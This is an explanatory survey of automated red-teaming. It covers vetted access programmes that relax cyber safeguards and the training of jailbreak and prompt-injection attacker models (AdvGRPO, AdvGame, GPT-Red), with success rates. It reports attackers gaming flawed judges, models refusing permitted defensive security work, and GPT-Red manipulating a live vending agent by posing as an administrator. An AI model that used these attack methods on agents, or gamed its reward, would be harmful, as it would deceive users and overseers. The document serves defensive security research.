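A tester who uses a closed model to write attacks must follow the developer's usage policy and get past the safeguards that enforce it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered weaker safeguards to vetted customers, mainly for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other form, which only vetted organisations in cyberdefence and the life sciences can use. Since the underlying model is the same, testing Fable and Mythos as attackers on the same targets could show how much the safeguards alone reduce an attacker's success. The ETH study could not separate the effect of safeguards from that of capability, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini differ in both.

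Security teams get access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised to widen the programme, which then gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers and has included Mythos models:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
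|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |

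Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and anything the user says is malicious. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and testing for clients requires a separate application. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

It is less clear how far the programme helps people who test AI models. An injection that gets a company's own agent to leak files fits the description of authorised red-teaming fairly well, but many HarmBench goals don't. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, not those for other fields such as biology, so the model could still refuse to write a jailbreak about chemical weapons for an approved tester. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, which would exclude an independent researcher like Owiredu-Ashley.

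OpenAI's arrangements are similar. It offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access, and the most permissive, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was intended for uses including authorised red-teaming. In August 2026, it introduced two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue gives members general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which members can use to test security and check that exploits work.

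Reports differ on how far the Blue tier relaxes the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says Sol comes without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Infosecurity Magazine says it has system-level safeguards.

Testers had been complaining that models blocked their work. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had begun to block exploit development that it had helped with days earlier. One researcher, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume his sessions. By August, Axios was reporting that the leading models refused defenders' requests at high rates.

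Vetting can solve the problem quickly for some people. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Helton was blocked, then approved by Anthropic a few days after applying. The approval still excluded writing ransomware, but to Helton this looked more like a suggestion than a hard control. These accounts are anecdotes about software security and don't show how often models refuse to attack other models.

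A model may refuse to write an injection because one that reveals a fault to a bank would work equally well for a thief, and the request may look the same from either. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that safeguards against cyber misuse are hard to make both strong and precise, because the same skills have helpful and destructive uses. At the time, Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough for a general release of models like Mythos.

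Criminals can already use open-weight models that rarely refuse, so when a closed model refuses, they lose only its extra skill. The ETH results suggest that the difference in skill can still be large. GPT-5's largest advantage was in universal injections, which suit a criminal who plants text on a website without knowing what each visitor's agent will be doing.

When a model refuses, defenders also lose its extra skill as an attacker. They may fall back on a weaker attacker, get a success rate close to zero and mistake it for security. Refusals may even hinder defenders more than they hinder criminals. Hofer and colleagues changed their set-up and roughly halved the share of searches that ended in an empty injection or a written refusal. A determined criminal could presumably experiment in the same way, but a company running a standard test may never notice that its attacker was refusing.

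Vetting separates the two groups better because it depends on who is asking, not only on how they phrase the request. But it favours established organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand is delaying reviews. Testers who don't qualify have to use open-weight attackers or the public versions of closed models, which may refuse.

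## Small open-weight models trained to attack

A tester who can't get a commercial model to write attacks can download a small open-weight model and train it to write them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker with 280 billion parameters. The attackers in recent studies mostly have between 3 and 21 billion parameters, and some that rarely succeeded before training succeed on most goals after it.

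### Learning from a group of attacks

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, the target answers each one, and a judge scores the replies, usually from 0 to 1. Training then raises the probability of the attacks that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. The size of each change depends on the attack's advantage,

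$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attack $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attacks on one goal earn 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3.

| Attack | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
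| D | 0 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

The attacker becomes more likely to write attacks like A and less likely to write attacks like D. Attacks B and C had some success, but they are below average because A did so much better. On a harder goal, where the other three attacks had all scored 0, an attack with a reward of 0.2 would have had a large positive advantage.

If every attack in the group fails completely, the rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing. When Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt-injection attacker against well-defended models in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, its rewards stayed near zero for this reason. They then trained it against both an easy model and a well-defended one, with partial credit for succeeding against only one of the two. Some tactics it learned on the easy model also worked on the hard one, which gave the training successful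 attacks to reinforce.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that a slight inconsistency in the judge can change the attacker as much as a real success. If three attacks score 0 and the fourth scores 0.02, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get for a perfect score of 1. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe an attacker that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained against its own guardrails, the filters around a chatbot. The researchers add 0.1 to the denominator, which would cut the advantage to 0.14 for the score of 0.02 but only to 1.41 for the perfect score.

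### AdvGRPO

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three of Alibaba's Qwen models as jailbreak attackers. They call the method AdvGRPO. They trained the attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because a fairly strong target produced attacks that worked better and transferred better to other models. They took the goals from AdvBench, the list of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and held out part of the list for testing.

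GPT-4.1 was also the judge during training. It rated each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal ($a$), harmfulness ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the reward was

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

An irrelevant reply gets no reward, however harmful it is. But a relevant, detailed reply can get 0.5 even if it is completely harmless, so the attacker could collect a good deal of reward without a jailbreak. A separate classifier from HarmBench counted the successful attacks, which should have excluded such replies from the reported results.

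A second reward, with half the weight, measured how faithful the attacker's own message was to the goal, how closely it followed the suggested strategy and how coherent it was. A program set this reward to zero when the attacker seemed to be answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it, a common failure in longer conversations.

For these conversations, the researchers continued training the single-message attackers. The attacker saw each reply before writing its next message, and each message earned its own reward. Rewarding every message for the final outcome is simpler, but it also reinforces messages that didn't help the attack. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and had the target answer the last message again. The attack still worked 53% of the time.

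Scoring each message separately can undervalue a harmless opening that makes a later request succeed, and He and colleagues found that successful conversations usually began with harmless messages. AdvGRPO partly accounts for this by also scoring how well the messages build on one another.

The table gives success rates against GPT-4.1 on the AdvBench test goals. All the attackers received the same kind of attack instructions.

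| Attacker | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, as supplied | 15.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, as supplied | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as supplied | 0% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 79.1% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 14.1% | 10.8% |
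| Gemma 3 12B, refusals removed | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned not to refuse | 2.5% | 11.6% |

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate with a single message by 56.7 percentage points. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 goals, which would give a margin of error of about eight points either way at a 72.5% success rate, so chance can't explain the gain, though it could explain the difference between the trained 7B and 14B models. On HarmBench goals, which were not part of the training, the 7B model's success rate also rose, from 29.0% to 69.5% with one message and from 37.0% to 84.5% with several.

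### Is willingness enough?

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing a model's refusals does not teach it to attack. The best evidence is their comparison of three versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. The version with refusals removed attacked no better than the ordinary one, while the version trained to attack did far better than both.

However, ordinary Qwen2.5 models refused to write attacks only about one time in a thousand or less in the self-play study described earlier, so removing their refusals could not have helped much. The comparison shows that a willing model can still be a poor attacker, but it doesn't show how much removing refusals would help a model that often refuses.

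Qwen3.5-9B is a better example of a reluctant model. Before training, it failed on every goal, and it often identified the task as adversarial in its written reasoning and held back. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the task, and the model stopped holding back after about ten training steps. Its rise from 0% to 79.1% therefore reflects both greater willingness to attack and greater skill. A version of the older Qwen3-8B with refusals removed, which also reasoned before writing, reached 11.6%. If the two models are similar enough to compare, most of the rise came from skill.

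The GPT-4o result is surprising because GPT-4o is far more capable in general than a 7B model. But the same fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded on 45.8% of goals when it used Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation, instead of the study's own instructions. The models trained to attack had learned to follow those instructions, which were new to the other models, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the gap. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to comply may also have made it worse at other tasks.

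Unlike the others, the trained models had also attacked GPT-4.1 itself during training. The results clearly show that training helps, but they understate how well a model that doesn't refuse can attack when given a good search method and more attempts. Panfilov and colleagues' stronger attackers had both and did well.

### Training for goals stated in plain language

AdvGRPO's goals are all requests for harmful content, but a company may want to test for something else, such as code that imports software packages that don't exist. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to accept a new goal described in ordinary language. They started from the standard model, with its safety training intact.

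A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, first turns the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a list of criteria for the judge. The small model writes an attack from one example and one disguise. It was trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. Training covered 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive content, and the test included six new ones, mostly about unsafe code.

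The success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the goals used in training and from 20.9% to 29.4% on the new goals. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, but a tester choosing by performance on the training goals would not have picked it.

The drop from 85% to 29.4% exaggerates how badly the skill carried over. A model judged attacks on the familiar goals, while fixed programs from garak, NVIDIA's testing toolkit, judged attacks on the new ones. Some new goals scored zero for every attacker because Qwen3-235B had changed the goal's details so much that the program's test no longer matched it. But there were also signs of overfitting, as three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, while success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

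This attacker also relies on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, for its examples and disguises, so anyone using it on a new goal needs both models. The untrained Qwen3-8B had the same help, so the attacker's gains over it come from training.

### Training the attacker and defender together

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker mainly to produce a safer defender. Their method, AdvGame, first appeared in December 2025. It uses separate models for the attacker and defender, unlike the self-play study, which used one model for both.

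The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests and must keep their meaning. It wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of rewarding the attacker for any bad outcome for the defender. Under that rule, an attack that made the defender produce gibberish would count as a success.

AdvGame's judge gives no scores. It compares two attacks on the same request, along with the defender's replies, and picks the better one. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

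$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\rho(x_w)}{\rho_0(x_w)}-\log\frac{\rho(x_l)}{\rho_0(x_l)}.$$

Here $x_w$ is the winning attack and $x_l$ is the losing one, $\rho$ is the probability the current attacker gives an attack, and $\rho_0$ is the probability the original model gave it. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the attacker may move from the original model. The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises relative to that ratio under the original model.

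AdvGame produced a respectable but not exceptional attacker. The table gives success rates on HarmBench goals against the ordinary versions of two models. AdvGame's attacker wrote ten attacks per goal without seeing any replies, and a goal counted as a success if at least one attack worked.

| Target | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
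| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |

Sending ten messages without feedback takes much less compute than a GCG search, so coming close to GCG on Qwen is a good result. But AdvGRPO's 7B attacker succeeded on 55.5% of HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B with a single message, even though it had trained against GPT-4.1. The two tests may have used different parts of HarmBench, and the attackers had different base models. AdvGRPO still looks like the better way to get a strong attacker, as expected of a method that trains against a fixed, fairly strong target.

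Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO and found it unstable. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained an attacker and defender together with GRPO without that problem. They trained the attacker on its own first, because otherwise the defender soon dominated. They also put the different kinds of reward on a common scale before adding them. GRPO can evidently work in this setting, but it seems to need more care than DPO.

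### Learning the judge's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including attacks that only exploit flaws in the scoring. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacker had to make the target model produce a particular phrase, but it could pick both the phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about StruQ.

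One of the Commonwealth Bank's tests asks the attacker to write a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector will miss. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful, so the bank gives no reward unless the text contains the correct number.

The bank's judge for conversations, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also made mistakes. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had marked as successful, even though its own explanation suggested that the reply had done something other than what the attack was for. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that none had reached its goal. This doesn't show how often the judge was wrong overall, because they had selected doubtful cases, and it doesn't show that the attacker had learned to exploit the errors. But each false success would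 still have reinforced an attack that had failed.

Reward programs can be just as easy to exploit. In early trials, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, using a single garak program for the reward. Their program for malware checked only whether the reply contained code. One of their successful examples is a request for a simple network-monitoring script, which a system administrator might routinely make. They saw attackers exploit the reward more in these trials than in the main experiment, where the attacker faced many goals with different criteria.

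AdvGame tests the judge's effect more cleanly. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each reply separately instead of comparing two, the rewards during training looked better, but the finished defender was worse. HarmBench attacks on it succeeded 14.1% of the time instead of 4.7%. The models had apparently learned to raise their scores without getting better at the task. This seems less likely to happen with comparisons, perhaps because the judge doesn't have to keep to a consistent scale.

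The usual precaution is to use a different judge for the final test, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also checked its results against human ratings. Human checks matter because two model judges can share a weakness. AdvGRPO's attackers came to rely heavily on fiction, for example, and both judges might score a vivid thriller scene as usable instructions. Nasr and colleagues read all their successful attacks to rule out such errors.

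### Attacks that work on only one target

Wen and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B to attack different targets, then tested each copy on the other targets. The attacks were prompt injections that tried to make an agent use a particular tool. They also trained every copy except the one in the top row against Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target.

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
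|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The attacker in the top row succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B but never against four of the five models in the table. The attacker that succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5. But an attacker trained against both models succeeded against GPT-5 in 72% of attempts. A tester who used only an attacker trained against other models could therefore have mistaken GPT-5 for a secure model.

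Several jailbreak studies found a milder form of the same problem. The 3B attacker trained by He and colleagues succeeded 91% of the time against the model it had trained against but only 42% against others. Training against a harder target, or a mixture of targets, gave better transfer. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the attacker trained against the easiest target transferred worst, succeeding 57% of the time compared with about 84% for the others. The best training target therefore seems to be one that is hard to attack but against which attacks still succeed often enough for the attacker to learn.

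Models have different weak points, so an attacker's success depends on more than how hard the target is to attack. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained on Qwen2.5 succeeded 57.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 but failed badly against some other families. It also did better against a version of Llama 3.1 8B with added defences (39.2%) than against the ordinary version (11.5%).

AdvGRPO's attackers transferred unusually well to models they had not trained against. With several messages, the trained 14B model succeeded on 88% to 93% of AdvBench goals against Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Seeing the new target's replies may have helped, since the attacker can change its approach during the conversation. Against Gemma, the trained 7B model succeeded on 87.5% of goals with several messages but only 53.3% with one. However, all three targets are small open models that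 may simply be easy to jailbreak, and there are no results for untrained attackers against them for comparison.

Finished attack messages seem to transfer to new targets less well than the attacker models that write them. *Red-TTT* (2026) keeps training its attacker while it attacks a particular target. When the researchers replayed the resulting messages against other models, 7.5% to 29% succeeded. Messages from an attacker without this extra training did no better, so the training had not made the attacks transfer less well. Replayed messages are fixed, so neither set could be adjusted when a new target refused.

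### What general benchmarks miss

These results make it hard to predict attack strength from a general benchmark. A few hundred steps of training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 15.8% to 72.5%, but probably wouldn't improve its exam scores much. On the capability-gap curve, an attacker without this training would need to raise its score on the MMLU-Pro exam from about 50% to 82% for a similar gain. This comparison is rough because the curve allows many attempts per goal.

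Training also removed most of the difference between large and small attackers. When allowed up to five messages, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded about twice as often as the 7B model before training, and both reached 90% afterwards. SEMA, another trained attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, succeeded about as often on AdvBench with 3 billion parameters (92.3%) as with 14 billion (92.5%).

But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better model to score higher. On HarmBench, the larger AdvGRPO attacker scored 91.0% and the smaller one 84.5%. *MJ* (2026) also found that attackers built on the newer Qwen3 beat those built on Qwen2.5 after the same kind of training, including against unfamiliar targets. An attacker's general capability probably still matters, especially against targets much stronger than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

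A developer who tests a new model against downloadable attacker models that haven't been trained to attack may measure a low success rate that a few days of training would raise substantially. Training an attacker against the new model before release gives a better estimate of how well people could attack it.

### Why open weights matter

GRPO changes the attacker's parameters after every batch of attacks, so the tester needs access to them. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, as Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, but the companies decide what customers may train them for. The target can be closed because the method uses only its replies, so Bullwinkel and colleagues could train against GPT-4.1 from outside OpenAI.

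A company or a university department can afford the hardware. AdvGRPO used four A100 GPUs, a model released in 2020. AdvGame used 16 of the newer H200s for up to 48 hours, but it also trained a defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and the bank trained only a small set of added weights, which takes much less memory than training the whole model.

The number of queries to the target can be a bigger obstacle. The bank's runs had 50 rounds, each with 12 attacks for each of four goals, or 2,400 attacks in total. Wen and colleagues went through a list of 310 goals 40 times, with eight attacks per goal each time, or 99,200 attacks. They warn that a provider may notice this many hostile messages and ban the account. A company testing its own system doesn't have this problem.

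Such a company may also have data that it can't send elsewhere, like customer records or the details of its filters. It can run an open-weight attacker on its own machines, but if a hosted model does the judging, the attacks and replies still go to an outside provider. This is one reason to train a small local judge too. The bank tried Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, which after training agreed with Opus 4.8 on 92.3% of replies. Laya learned from Opus's verdicts, so it may have picked up the same mistakes.

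Open weights also make results easier to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues could run SEMA on their own test goals because its developers had shared the trained models. Their experiment is harder to repeat exactly because it used GPT-4.1 as both target and judge, and OpenAI can change or withdraw that model. Padmakumar and colleagues used downloadable models for every role, so another team could repeat their whole experiment years later. Criminals can use open weights to train attackers too, and they have no reason to publish their results.

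## A closed model trained to attack: OpenAI's GPT-Red

An AI developer can train a much larger attacker than those in the last section and use it on models it has not yet released. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker, also called GPT-Red. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model, and they call this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red is mainly a prompt-injection attacker, and OpenAI keeps it inside the company.

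OpenAI was already training attacker models before GPT-Red. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked on both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. They point out that injections are hard to automate because an attacker might want almost anything, even just a reply in another language, and no single grader can recognise every kind of success. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in an agent that clicks and types in a user's browser. GPT-Red's training covers many more kinds of task, each with its own test of success.

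### One round of self-play

GPT-Red learned by self-play, with separate models as attacker and defender. A round runs roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a task and a defender to carry it out. Many of the tasks come from the data OpenAI uses to train its models for ordinary work, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program.
2. The program picks the place where the attack may go, for example one file that the defender will read. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory, and usually shows it the user's latest message and the file's original contents.
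3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the final version keeps to the rules. If it doesn't, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
5. The program puts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender resumes the task from there.
6. A program or a model judge checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. Both models then learn from their rewards.

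The trial runs in step 3 don't count towards the reward. An attack that worked by luck in a trial may well fail in the run that counts, so GPT-Red does best with attacks that work reliably.

GPT-Red only has to reach its goal with a valid attack, but the defender has to both resist the attack and finish the user's task, so their rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could learn to stop working whenever it noticed anything odd, which is how Mistral Nemo avoided many attacks in Bounite and Iklassov's study.

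GPT-Red drafts its attacks in a terminal, where it can edit files and write programs that send the defender many variations at once. In one exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. After a trial, it can receive judges' comments, sometimes the full record of what the defender did, and often the probability of each token in the defender's output. Criminals attacking a closed model would rarely have this much information, so GPT-Red's results are those of a well-informed attacker.

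Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker succeeds more often when it revises its drafts. The attacker was an internal "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI did not train to refuse. It attacked a GPT-5 model either with many independent drafts or with the same number of drafts written in sequence, each informed by earlier results. The sequential drafts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. Revision helped less in PAIR, possibly because its attackers were far weaker models from 2023.

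### What the attacker may change

GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a small set of unimportant files in each task, because an attacker that could rewrite anything the defender reads would win without finding a real weakness. If the defender is searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one result but can't alter how the search tool works. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red might change a downloaded market report, but it can't change the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. In some tasks, the attack must also stay within a length limit or match the format of the original data.

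GPT-Red can also make images with OpenAI's image generator and hide instructions in them. If it replaces a scanned document, the new image has to keep the facts and figures the defender needs for the user's task. Otherwise the defender would lose its reward for failing a task that had become impossible.

The jailbreak tasks have two further checks. One rejects a message that already contains the harmful material and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply. The other rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

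Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective after looking at examples, but they give no error rate. Attackers found ways to exploit the scoring in the direct-injection tasks. In one task, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted any such reply as a violation, although few people would call it a security failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes improved grading for the later tests of GPT-5.6 that removes ambiguity and is harder to exploit.

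### Why GPT-Red trained against several defenders

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled into repeating a narrow set of tricks, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had done. Using several defenders with different strengths makes this less effective, because a trick that beats one may fail against the next. This gives GPT-Red an incentive to use its trial runs to find each defender's weaknesses.

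Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an early version against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker was adapting to each opponent. That interpretation is reasonable because the same attacker found all the attacks, but testing the attacker on nine defenders it had not trained against would give stronger evidence.

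Letting the defenders learn also improved the attacker. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it practised on, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker almost always beat earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, so the attacker doesn't seem to have lost its earlier strategies. For these experiments, OpenAI started with a helpful-only attacker and a smaller GPT-5 defender and used only direct injections. The pattern might be less regular for injections against agents.

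The attacks also became less crude as training went on. Early ones told the target to ignore its instructions. Later ones included what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text resembles the target's own written reasoning and the target treats it as something it has already worked out. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team had never seen this class of attack before. This is better evidence of an attacker model inventing attacks than Hagendorff and colleagues' study, where the attackers mostly chose among strategies that people had given them.

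### How well GPT-Red attacks

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human attackers uses scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's post on GPT-Red, the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

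However, the people and GPT-Red worked under different conditions. The human attacks came from a competition with its own rules, while GPT-Red could test its drafts with OpenAI's tools. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could try out drafts. Some of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore probably comes from repeated testing, which people could also do if they had the tools and the time.

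Training accounts for another part of the gap. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of trial runs, and it tended to do more trial runs. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The competition can't show whether this is true, because its organisers fixed the scenarios in advance.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 also attacked a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker tried to make the agent leak private data in ten simulated scenarios. It could choose the order of the tasks and use what it learned from one task in the next. Across three runs each, the two attackers did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

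GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and used the same set-up, so the difference between them comes from GPT-Red's extra training. This makes the test a cleaner comparison than the one with people, but it covered only ten tasks and one small target model, so it gives little indication of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. The advantage may also not be entirely due to skill. GPT-5.5 has ordinary safety training, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how often it refused to attack. A few refusals on the harder tasks could look like a lack of ability.

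The third test used a real agent called Vendy, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy was built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, and it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a close simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three. OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

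The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent. However, no other attacker tried the same goals, so a weaker one might also have achieved them. GPT-Red succeeded by posing as a trusted administrator. Such claims of authority mostly failed against GPT-5 in the ETH study, so Vendy may have been a fairly easy target.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models safer, and it used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. A low success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 is more secure in general or that it has learned to recognise GPT-Red's style.

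Wallace and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training against a trained attacker makes a defender more robust. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, they trained copies of a defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust, as measured on direct injections it had not seen in training. Comparisons between OpenAI's released models can't isolate this effect because the models differ in many other ways.

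In a repeat of the competition exercise, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the rates from OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol, the most capable of the three, than against the smaller models, so greater capability showed no extra protection in these tests.

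The 84% and the later rates of less than 4% measure different things, so they can't be read as a fall in the attacker's success. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while OpenAI calculates the later rates by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defender. An attacker that tries 25 drafts and succeeds only with the last one succeeds in the scenario, but its success rate per query is 4%.

The average success rate per attempt doesn't show what share of scenarios the attacker beat at least once. With 25 queries per scenario and Sol's rate of 3.77%, that share could be anywhere from about 4% to about 62%, even if the queries were independent. The rate per attempt is still a fair way to compare models, and its steady fall from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 is clear evidence of improvement against this attacker. OpenAI ran the exercise without the external safeguards that protect its products, so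 the rates for a finished product should be lower.

OpenAI also kept some of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. It ranked a set of attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one set of tasks from each general area, such as web search, and left out coding agents entirely. GPT-5.6's average robustness, the share of attacks it resisted, rose above 50% on every held-out test, with a high of 89%.

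Close to half of the attacks may still have succeeded on the worst of these tests. These tests were harder than the competition exercise because OpenAI had chosen many of the attacks for their strength and GPT-5.6 had not trained on any of them. The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that GPT-5.6 learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. But GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have partly learned GPT-Red's style.

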